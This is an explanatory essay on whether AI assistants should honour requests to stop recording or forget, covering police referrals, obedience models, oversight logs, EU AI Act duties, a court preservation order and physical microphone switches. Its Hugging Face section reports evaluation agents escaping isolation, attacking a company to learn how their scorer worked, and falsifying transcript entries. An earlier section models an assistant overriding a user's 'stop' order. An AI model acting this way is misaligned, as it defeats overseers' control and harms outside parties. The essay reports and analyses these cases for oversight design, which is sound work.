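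OpenAI says that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many of the referred users were dangerous and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The first of OpenAI's planned Community Safety Reports is due in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

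OpenAI actively looks for harm to children. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) describes the company's continuing work to detect, block and report abuse, and announces a new detection tool and support for investigators. When a government asks for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires either valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

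Anthropic's stated test is broader in one respect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes the company's privacy policy of 10 September, which allows disclosure to law enforcement where the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The woman faces a felony charge over messages in a chat that she described as a diary. According to the article, hers was at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August.

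In a later case, from November, a man in South Korea who was angry at Claude's answers threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent his messages and personal information to the FBI, and that officers searched his flat for explosives. They found none and decided he posed no danger. He told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke. Few people would want a company to ignore a bomb threat, but this false alarm brought police into his home, and he might yet face charges.

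At both companies, software flags conversations and human reviewers decide whether to involve the police. The users had also typed their messages to the company's own service. An assistant that decides on its own to keep recording a family after one of them has told it to stop would be claiming much more authority than these systems have.

### When the person makes mistakes

Some exceptions are meant to protect the person who makes the request. The basic off-switch game, in which a robot does best by letting a human stop it, assumes that this person always knows whether recording is good for her. Suppose instead that she is wrong one time in five, both when recording would help her and when it would harm her, and that the system starts out 95% sure it would help. As before, a useful recording is worth +2 to her and a harmful one −5.

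| What the system does | Recording is good for her (0.95) | Recording is bad for her (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records regardless | +2 | −5 | 1.65 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to her | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × −5 = −1 | 1.47 |

Deferring now does worse than always recording, because she refuses so many recordings that would have helped her. Her saying "stop" does not change the system's decision. Mistaken refusals make up 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 of all cases, and correct ones only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the system calculates that about 83% of her refusals are errors. With these payoffs and her error rate, it should override her whenever its confidence, before she refuses, that recording would help her is above about 91%.

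Whether the system should override her then depends on whether its 95% estimate is right. If the true figure is 70%, as in the earlier example, deferring is worth 0.82 and recording anyway is worth −0.1. Compared with deferring, overriding her gains 0.18 if the estimate is correct but loses 0.92, about five times as much, if the system is this overconfident.

The calculation also doesn't justify overriding an abuser, because the table counts only the interests of the person asking. He isn't mistaken when he says "stop", since silence suits him. A justification for overriding him has to count the harm to his partner directly, as the court did in Tarasoff. The argument from human error mostly supports recording people for their own good, which is a much less attractive exception. It might apply, for example, to a patient who declines notes of a doctor's instructions and then forgets what the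 doctor said.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how a robot could arrive at such confidence and when the confidence would mislead it. In their model a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. She knows what she values, and the robot has to work it out from the orders. She is "noisily rational", which means that she can order any action but is more likely to order a better one. One robot simply does as she says. The other estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what those preferences recommend, even if she has just asked for something else. Its expected gain over the first robot is the *autonomy advantage*:

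Δ = E[value to her of the robot's own choice − value to her of the action she ordered]

When the robot's model of her is correct and she is not perfectly rational, the best robot of the second kind does better overall than the obedient one. As it learns, it obeys her less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best available. The more erratic she is, the more it eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

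The advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In the simulations, a robot with this kind of model disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included things she didn't care about was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that simply followed orders.

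The more damaging mistake would be easy to make with privacy. An assistant's model might include the usefulness of notes and the harm from leaks, but not the discomfort of having a machine listen. If a woman with nothing to hide asked it to stop listening, on a device that had never leaked, no preferences the assistant could represent would make her order the best choice. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this type will never follow such an order. The assistant would treat her request as an error and keep listening, and the better it thought its security was, the more certain it would be that she was mistaken.

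Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect a flawed model of a person's preferences. The robot starts with a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, in which it always obeys but also works out what it would have done by itself. The test requires the robot to estimate preferences by picking those that make the person's orders most probable. If the model is sound, a robot using this method should agree with nearly every order when it judges that order separately from the others. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot should then keep obeying. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and no real people, so they don't show how often a household assistant would be wrong. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the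 side of obedience.

### Listening for the exception

The main objection to this position is that even an assistant with an excellent model of people has to hear a conversation to find out whether an exception applies, and by then it has already disobeyed the request.

Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests to stop come from someone hiding serious harm (the real figure is unknown). To find those ten, the system must keep listening after all 10,000 requests, so it disobeys 9,990 harmless ones even if it never misjudges a conversation. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. The *Tarasoff* court accepted that saving lives would involve false alarms, but it was considering therapists who already knew about a threat.

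The people the exception is meant to protect also need to be able to rely on the request. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may ask the smart speaker to stop listening before she phones a friend. If it detects talk of violence and keeps a record in her partner's account, he may be able to read her plans.

One reply is to let the system judge only from what it heard before the request. If a man screams threats at someone during a call that an assistant is transcribing, then orders it to stop, the assistant can act on the threats without listening further. It could offer the other person on the call a way to get help, or pass the existing transcript to a human reviewer. The information available would be close to what Moore knew and to what the AI companies review now. This approach suits chat assistants and meeting recorders, which usually have plenty of information by the time anyone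 objects. A smart speaker that has been waiting for its wake word has almost no information to judge from, and an abuser who thinks ahead will give the order before making any threats.

Another reply is that the system may refuse if it does so openly, by saying that it won't stop and leaving its recording light on. Nobody is then misled about being recorded, and anyone can leave the room or unplug the device. However, an abuser can do the same, and the refusal shows him that he is under suspicion while his partner is standing next to the device. Recording secretly might help her more that evening. But if a device may say it has stopped when it hasn't, nobody can rely on it when it says so, including her when she phones her friend. Open refusal is therefore the only kind that lets people keep relying on the device when it agrees to stop, but it may be too dangerous in a violent home.

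The most promising reply is to let the person at risk choose the exception in advance. Hildenbrand's friend could set a phrase that makes her speaker call for help even after somebody has told it to stop. The device would only need to match sound against that phrase, as it does with a wake word, and could discard everything else. It would not have to judge whether an argument sounded dangerous. The microphone would still be on, so the manufacturer should tell every buyer that an emergency phrase may still work after a spoken "stop", and that the hardware mute disables the phrase too. The manufacturer would not have to reveal whether anyone in a given home has set one.

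This leaves some people out. Someone in danger may not manage to say the phrase. Young children can't set one up, and the parent who would do it for them may be the person they need protection from. An abuser who controls the account might find the setting and remove it. If the design let him choose an ordinary word, he could also have the device start recording whenever his partner said it. A phrase that only calls an emergency service would be harder to misuse this way.

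## The case for keeping records for oversight

An assistant can obey every request to stop recording while its operator still logs what the assistant did. People who favor such logs want somebody to be able to find out later what the system did, even if the user has asked it to forget. This doesn't require the AI to judge whether a conversation is dangerous.

The argument is strongest for AI agents, which can send messages, run programs or spend money. These actions can affect people who never agreed to the user's request for secrecy. If an agent sends a false accusation to someone's employer, the employee has good reason to find out how it happened, and the user's request to forget could destroy the evidence. The user may also need the record, for instance to show a bank that the agent made a payment she never approved.

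A forget request may not come from the user. An agent that works with a user's permissions can often do whatever the user can, which may include deleting the history. If deleting the history also deleted the operator's safety log, a malfunctioning agent, or a hacker who had taken one over, could use those permissions to erase the evidence. So defenders of oversight want at least one log that neither the user nor the agent can delete.

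### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but they left each other messages in a shared software store, got online, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

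Stored records let OpenAI and Hugging Face realise they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and three days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

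Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Their investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relied mainly on a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, many of them fragments of files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

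The investigators used these records to work out that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They identified the agent that started the board and found that another had coordinated much of the work, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

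The agents' written reasoning helped explain why they attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for answers. The two accounts differ even with the reasoning available, and a list of network connections couldn't settle the disagreement.

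Some of the most useful records were old ones. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone could upload a file it needed, which would have looked like a minor oddity at the time. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. An operator can't keep only the records that will matter, because it doesn't yet know which ones they are.

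This is probably the best argument for keeping logs, but without a limit it would justify keeping everything forever. According to The Decoder, METR's long list of questions for such investigations includes whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. More data would help answer all of these.

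The agents in this case were working on test problems, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Keeping the transcripts therefore had very little effect on anyone's privacy. The incident is a strong reason to keep records of what capable agents do, but a much weaker reason to keep what a patient tells a chatbot about her health.

### What the records missed

A record is no use if nobody acts on it. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second investigation in early July found that agents had taken over the software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. The company estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed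 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The records also had gaps. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and most transcripts were missing a little of what the agent had done. Wijk and colleagues think they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week, which is good coverage for an incident of this size.

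More worryingly, agents falsified some of the records. Because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts, some developed a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries falsified this way. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

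OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues describe, unless the graders and monitors use a different copy. Either way, an operator should not rely on a log that the agent helps to write. For example, if the agent sends an email, the mail server should keep its own record of it.

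There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. People who want better oversight therefore have a reason besides privacy to prefer short, well-organised logs.

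### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, and tools employers use to choose between job applicants. A general household assistant would usually fall outside these categories.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. The AI Act does not require a full copy of everything people say to the system.

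Two other articles cover how long the logs must be kept. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the duty of *providers*, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* does the same for *deployers*, the organisations that use the system.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum period |
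|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make automatic logging possible | None given |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | Six months |

Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. But both articles make an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operator therefore can't rely on the AI Act alone to justify keeping whatever records it likes.

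None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

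For remote biometric identification, Article 12 gives a short list of what the log must contain:

- when each use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- who checked the result.

The third item is a useful model for private conversations. If a camera scans a thousand faces and matches one, the minimum log contains only that face. An investigator can still use the log to examine a match that may have led to an arrest, but it would be less useful for finding people the system failed to recognise.

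The same amending regulation lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. This power covers many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as is the case for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, which limits the risk that a safety log is used for something else.

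### Temporary and incognito chats

AI companies already keep some records of chats that their users might think have disappeared. In 2025, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's Temporary Chat that it might keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic kept Claude's incognito chats for about 30 days too. Google kept temporary Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, saying it needed them to respond to users and process any feedback. Companies revise these terms fairly often, so it's worth checking the current ones before sharing anything sensitive.

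These periods had exceptions. OpenAI could keep chats for longer where security or the law required it. Anthropic could keep conversations that its systems flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifier scores for those conversations for up to seven. Some business customers could get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers once it has responded. Even under such a contract, Anthropic reserved the right to keep what it needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

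"Temporary" in these products mainly means that the chat is left out of the user's history and the assistant's memory. That is enough for someone planning a surprise party on a computer they share with their family, but not for someone who wants no record to exist anywhere.

Operators keep a copy because some people use chatbots to plan fraud or violence, and those people would choose the temporary mode if it left no trace. But an operator can flag chats as they happen and keep only those. The remaining reason to store the others is to catch misuse that the software missed at first, such as a pattern across several accounts that emerges only a week later. This does happen, but catching it requires keeping many harmless conversations to find a few harmful ones.

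### The New York Times order

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order was made for a copyright infringement lawsuit rather than for safety. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

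The order covered chats that users had deleted and Temporary Chats, both of which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to businesses that used OpenAI's programming interface without a zero-retention contract. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. So the people with the least protection were mostly ordinary users, who had no part in the lawsuit. One of them asked to intervene on privacy grounds, and Wang refused.

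District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. The company resumed its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it included nothing written while the preservation order was in force. Removing names and addresses helps protect users' privacy, but people often describe their lives to a chatbot in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

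This case is awkward for defenders of oversight logs. Even if an operator collects a log only to investigate safety problems, it can't control who will read the log if a court can order the company to produce it. A judge can also override a promise to delete something in 30 days. Customers with zero-retention contracts were unaffected because OpenAI was not storing their conversations. The surest way to protect the words of a private conversation is therefore never to log them.

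### Smaller logs

Most replies to the case for oversight accept that some record should exist and try to make it less intrusive. The most important reply is to log what the AI does and leave out what the person says. The log would include only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or changing a file. If someone talked through a divorce with an assistant and it took no such action, nothing would be logged.

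An action log leaves two problems. First, it would not show harm done by words alone, as when a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon or encourages them to hurt themselves. Second, much of the evidence about why an agent acted is in its reasoning, which was useful in the Hugging Face investigation but usually repeats what the user said. An operator that keeps the reasoning therefore also keeps a good part of the conversation.

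Keeping logs briefly limits the damage from leaks and lawsuits, but investigators need time to notice that something went wrong. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 72 hours, most of the evidence would have been gone by 20 July. A 30-day limit would have saved the records of the attack but not the note from 12 May, which was 69 days old by then. A six-month limit would have saved both. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short list of actions for months and any sealed text for only a few weeks. Investigators would then lose some old reasoning, which seems acceptable for private conversations but less so for an AI company's internal tests, where nobody's privacy is at stake.

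Sealing a log means encrypting it so that staff can't read it in their normal work. The operator might hold half of the key and an outside body the other half, with a separate record of each time they open the log and why. This would stop a curious employee and make a hacker's job much harder, but it might not stop a court, which could order both holders to cooperate. Proving to a user that a log is sealed is a harder technical problem than sealing it.

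Sealing also makes it harder to find problems that nobody has reported. Software could check the agent's behaviour before the log is sealed and raise an alarm about any problems, much as OpenAI's new monitoring does with the company's internal agents. But in a private conversation the software would have to read everything the user says, which raises the same problem as listening for an exception.

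The operator should not be the only one who can open the log, since the operator may be at fault. The METR and Redwood investigation is a useful but imperfect precedent. OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts and did not pay them for their assessment. But it agreed the scope of the inquiry with them, chose the first set of transcripts, and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to rely on their word for this, which is still better than relying on OpenAI's alone.

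The last reply is that the assistant should tell the user what will remain, which it should do anyway whenever it can't fully carry out a request to forget. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers to inform people when certain systems help make decisions about them. Neither rule requires an assistant to explain what will remain when someone asks it to forget. A useful answer would be specific, such as "I'll delete this conversation, but a record that I sent one email will remain for six months."

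### An email from a private conversation

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to keep no record of their conversation. She tells it that she is having tests for a heart condition, then asks it to email her manager that she will be away on Thursday. She approves the agent's draft, and the agent sends the email. She then tells it to forget everything. The next morning, her manager replies that he is sorry to hear about her heart.

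The email is in her sent folder and in his inbox, and her forget request can't reach his copy. An investigator who wants to know what went wrong could manage with these entries:

| Field | Example | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Session | A random code | Which entries belong together, without her name |
| Software | Model version and active safeguards | Whether other users may have the same problem |
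| Privacy requests | "No record" at 13:50, "forget" at 14:10 | What she asked for, and when |
| Action | Email to her manager | What the agent did, and whom it affected |
| Sources | Calendar, private conversation | Where the agent could have found the information |
| Approval | Fingerprint of the draft she approved at 14:02 | Which text she agreed to |
| Sent text | Fingerprint of the email | Which text went out |
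| Result | Mail server accepted it at 14:03 | That the email was really sent |

A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from the text and a secret key. Changing a single word gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. The key matters because the email is short and predictable. Without a key, someone could compute the codes for thousands of likely messages and see which one matched.

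The investigator gets a copy of the email from the woman or her manager, computes its fingerprint, and compares it with the two in the log. If it matches the fingerprint of the sent text but not that of the approved draft, the agent changed the message after she approved it, which is a serious fault. If all three match, she approved a draft that mentioned her heart, perhaps because she read it too quickly. The designers might then make the agent point out any private details before it asks for approval. In both cases, the investigator can reach a conclusion without seeing the conversation.

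The approval screen and the mail server should write their own entries, so that the agent can't falsify them. The operator should also seal the log, because even these few fields can reveal a lot. If the email had gone to a heart clinic or a divorce lawyer, the address alone would have exposed something private about her.

The investigator can't learn from the log why the agent added the diagnosis. The agent's reasoning might show why, but it would almost certainly mention her heart as well. If the operator has kept the reasoning under seal for a few weeks, it could ask her permission to open it, since it was her privacy that the agent violated. If she says no, the investigator can test the same version of the software on a made-up conversation to see whether it makes the same mistake. If the agent had sent her manager a threat, her permission would not be enough of a safeguard, because she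 might have asked the agent to send it. An independent body or a court would then have to decide whether to unseal the reasoning.

The agent should tell her about these entries before it sends anything, so that she can choose to write to her manager herself.

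## The case for removing the ability to listen

Obedience, exceptions and oversight logs all leave the microphone working and rely on software to handle the sound properly. Some designers think people should instead be able to make the microphone unable to work, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on the AI obeying.

A spoken request works only if the device hears it, recognises the words, works out what they cover, switches off the right parts and keeps them off. If each of these five steps worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one request in 20 would fail. Disconnecting the microphone doesn't depend on any of these steps.

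The more important argument is that obedience is least reliable when people need it most. An ordinary assistant will probably stop listening when its user tells it to. But nobody can count on an assistant to obey if a hacker has taken it over, its maker has quietly changed it with an update, or it has learned to pursue something its user didn't intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first got past the software barriers OpenAI had put around them, and an agent with enough access to a phone or speaker might get past a software mute too. It couldn't turn the microphone back on if a physical switch had disconnected it, because a software command can't close a gap in the circuit.

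Cutting the power also stops transcription by any program that an assistant has started and failed to shut down, and it leaves no new audio for the operator to log or a court to demand.

Hardware can contain tricks too, but a speaker's circuit stays the same after the sale. An engineer who takes one speaker apart can rely on the findings for every speaker built on the same board. Findings about the software may be out of date within a week, because the maker can change it overnight.

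### Four ways to silence a microphone

A software mute leaves the microphone running, and a program discards the signal or doesn't pass it on. The maker can undo the mute with an update, and a hacker or an AI agent can undo it by gaining control of the program. The same software usually controls the icon or light that shows the user the microphone is muted.

A button on the case does not prove that the mute is any stronger, because pressing it may only send the program an instruction. Do, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Powering for Privacy*, report Amazon's claim that muting an Echo speaker disconnects the microphone through a hardware switch, but the switch is inside the case, so an owner can't confirm this by looking. The protection also depends on how the switch works. Contacts that are moved by hand can only be reconnected by hand, but if a chip opens and closes the circuit, someone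 who can rewrite the chip's software may be able to reconnect the microphone remotely.

Unplugging a speaker cuts power to everything in it, and anyone in the room can see the loose cable. This doesn't work if the speaker has a battery, as many portable ones do. A remote-controlled socket is more convenient but less secure, since a stranger with a suitable transmitter might be able to switch it back on.

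Do and colleagues built Candid Mic, a microphone that has no power until the user opens its small hinged case. The microphone sits in the lid, and the base holds a row of photodiodes, which turn light into electricity. The wires between them cross the hinge. Opening the lid exposes the photodiodes to light and connects the wires. Closing it cuts the power in two ways, by covering the photodiodes and by separating the wires.

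In ordinary room light, the photodiodes supply the microphone with only about a millionth of a watt, far too little for Wi-Fi. Candid Mic instead reflects a radio signal from a separate transmitter. Sound changes an electrical property of the microphone, which shifts the frequency of the reflected signal, and a receiver turns those shifts back into sound. This works only if the room is light enough and the transmitter is well placed. Candid Mic also protects nobody if the smart speaker has its own microphone. Do and colleagues would like one company to sell speakers without microphones and another to sell the microphones, so that the company that profits from the data doesn't make the device that collects it.

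| Control | What happens to the microphone | Who could reverse it remotely | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software mute | It keeps working, and a program ignores its signal | The maker, a hacker, or any program with enough access | An icon or light, usually run by software |
| Switch that cuts the microphone's power | It loses power | Nobody, if only a hand can close the circuit; otherwise whoever controls the chip that closes it | The position of the switch, but rarely the break in the circuit |
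| Unplugged device | It loses power with everything else, unless there is a battery | Nobody, unless the socket is remote-controlled | The loose cable |
| Power supplied by the user | It has none until someone opens the lid | Nobody, unless there is a hidden power source | The lid and the gap in the wiring |

All four controls are weak against someone in the same room, such as a violent partner who can plug the speaker back in while nobody is looking. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, the paper that sets out the thinking behind Candid Mic, assumes that the attacker can't touch the device.

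### Controls that people can check

*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* proposes three principles for such controls:

1. *Direct physical manipulation*: people operate the sensor through an action whose effect they already understand from everyday life, such as covering a lens.
2. *Perceptible assurance*: people can easily notice whether the sensor is able to capture anything, and a physical link guarantees that what they notice is true.
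3. *Intent-aligned activation*: only a deliberate physical action turns the sensor on, and it turns off automatically when the person stops using it.

Tape over a laptop camera satisfies the first two, because it blocks the view and people understand why. Microphones are harder to block, because sound passes through most coverings. Some people put a towel over their smart speaker, but they can't tell how much it still picks up, so these designs focus on power.

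The third principle is that protection should not depend on the user remembering to restore it. Someone who plugs in a speaker to play music may forget to unplug it afterwards. Candid Mic has the same weakness, since a spring holds the lid open until the user closes it. The same research group's On-demand RFID avoids this problem. It is a tag, like the one in a door pass, with a gap in its antenna. Pressing the tag pushes a coloured conductive liquid into the gap so that a reader can scan it, and when the user lets go, trapped air pushes the liquid back. A microphone with a button that the user has to hold down while speaking would work in much the same way. Since 2018 Apple has applied a version of this idea to its laptops, in which closing the lid disconnects the microphone in hardware. This takes no extra effort because people close their laptops anyway.

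### Trust without protection

A control can protect people without reassuring them. PrivacyMic, another research design, uses an electronic filter to remove all audible sound before the signal reaches a processor. Software can't recover speech it never receives, but a user who knows nothing about circuits can't see this, so *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* suggests that such filters would probably do little for trust.

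A microphone that looks disconnected but still works is more dangerous. The same paper warns that a dishonest maker could hide a supercapacitor, a component that stores electrical charge, in a device like Candid Mic. The user would close the lid and see the wires separate, but the microphone would keep working on the stored charge. A visible gap in the wiring shows that one power source is disconnected but doesn't rule out another.

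Do and colleagues compared Candid Mic with an Amazon Echo Dot in an experiment with 16 people who were worried about eavesdropping by smart speakers. Each person tried both devices, half starting with Candid Mic and half with the Echo Dot, and rated how confident they were that the muted microphone could not hear them. Fourteen rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the Echo Dot higher, and one rated them equally. The median ratings were 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce.

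But the working prototype was too sensitive to its position and to the light for people to use freely, so the researchers simulated it. One of them watched the lid from behind a one-way mirror. When a participant opened it and spoke, a hidden microphone recorded the voice, and the researcher passed the recording to Alexa. A hidden battery powered the indicator. So 14 people trusted a closed lid more than a mute button without knowing about the hidden microphone, and closing the lid didn't cut that microphone's power. One participant came close to guessing: "I see the wires disconnected, but I feel that potentially it could be deception." The researchers told the participants about the simulation afterwards.

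The comparison also favoured Candid Mic, because participants watched a video about each device and could see the break in Candid Mic's wiring, but nobody told them about the hardware switch that Amazon says the Echo contains. Some of the difference may therefore come from what they knew about each device. Many of them had a background in computer science, so other buyers might react differently. The result still suggests that people who already distrust smart speakers are more confident in a disconnection they can see than in one they have to take on faith.

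*Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 200 Americans who cover their laptop cameras, and 61.5% could remember a recent time when they had left the camera uncovered by mistake. The researchers then designed a cover that closes automatically, using a film that is cloudy by default and turns clear when a current passes through it. When a sensor detects that the camera's indicator light has gone off, the film turns cloudy again. If the cover's battery dies, the film stays cloudy and blocks the camera.

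In the first version, the film also cleared automatically whenever the light came on. A participant in an early study pointed out that anyone who could switch on the light from a distance could open the cover. The researchers added a button, so the cover still closes automatically but only the user can open it. An attacker who keeps the light off now gains nothing, because the film stays cloudy.

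Twenty people compared videos of the new cover and an ordinary manual one. Fifteen rated the new cover higher on whether it would be closed when they wanted it closed, and three rated it lower. The median ratings were 5 for the new cover and 3 for the manual one on a five-point scale. There was no clear difference in ratings of whether the covers would block the camera completely. All 20 participants had previously forgotten to cover a camera, so they were likely to favor a cover that doesn't need remembering, and none of them tried the real device. The result suggests to designers that people may accept automation when it only reduces what a sensor can capture.

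### Muting a speaker at home

People who agree with all this may still not use the controls. For *Blackout and Obfuscator* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues visited 24 households with smart speakers and interviewed 30 people. In each home, participants tried the speaker's own mute button, a remote-controlled socket that cut its power, and a small ultrasound device that stopped its microphone from picking up speech. The later published version, *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2021), calls the socket PowerCut.

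All participants found the mute button the least convenient of the three, because they had to walk over to the speaker. They also trusted it less than the two add-ons, partly because the speaker's maker was not involved in the add-ons. Participants said they would trust an add-on less if it came from that company. Similarly, *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* reports that some of the 17 people without a smart speaker interviewed for *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) doubted that the makers would put users' interests ahead of their own.

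PowerCut gave the strongest protection of the three, but the speaker took a long time to restart, which one participant said they would find "especially irritating". It could also be hard to tell whether the speaker was on, because, as another participant noticed, a speaker without power looks exactly like one that is waiting for its wake word. The lights made this worse, since red meant "muted" on the speaker but "powered" on the socket, and some people took the socket's red light for a fault.

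An early version of the ultrasound device looked like a cage with a door, which the owner closed to stop the speaker from picking up sound. Two people tried it in a pilot study. They disliked having to touch it, couldn't see the speaker's lights through it, and thought closing the door would make them look obsessed with privacy. Candid Mic's lid requires much the same gesture, but people liked it, probably because Do and colleagues recruited people who were already worried. Most of the people Chandrasekaran and colleagues interviewed said they hadn't changed what they talked about near their speakers. One compared the add-ons to locking the door at night, as insurance against something that might never happen.

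Worrying about privacy may not be enough to make people act either. *Webcam Covering as Planned Behavior*, a 2018 study of 180 people, found that privacy concerns did not significantly predict whether someone covered their camera. Their attitudes to covering it, the people around them, and how much control they felt they had were better predictors. Some people also don't know enough to be worried. *What's up with Privacy?* (Manikonda, Deotale and Kambhampati, 2017) surveyed 51 science and engineering students, nearly all of whom used an Echo. Some had not known that it listened continuously for its wake word, and they became more concerned once the survey told them. The group was small and the survey is nine years old, and awareness may have improved since.

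Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues (2019), in *Making Privacy Graspable*, tried to make muting more noticeable with the Privacy Hat, which people place on top of an Echo Dot to mute it. Anyone who enters the room can see whether the hat is on. Participants in a focus group of four Echo owners wanted the hat to cover the speaker completely because that would feel more secure.

When a sensor beside the speaker detects that the hat is on top, a small computer triggers the Echo's own mute button through a wire that the researchers soldered on. The hat itself doesn't block sound, so a larger one would not have given any more protection. It protects no better than the button and is slightly less reliable, because the speaker could keep listening under the hat if the sensor failed. Tiefenau and colleagues planned to lend modified speakers to households for four weeks to see whether the hat made people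 mute more often, which can't be learned from the focus group.

### When an indicator light is evidence

Most people judge whether a device is listening by its light. The light is good evidence if the microphone cannot draw power without also lighting it, because then no program can turn on the microphone and keep the light off. If firmware, the software built into a component, decides when to turn on the light, anyone who can change the firmware can record with the light off.

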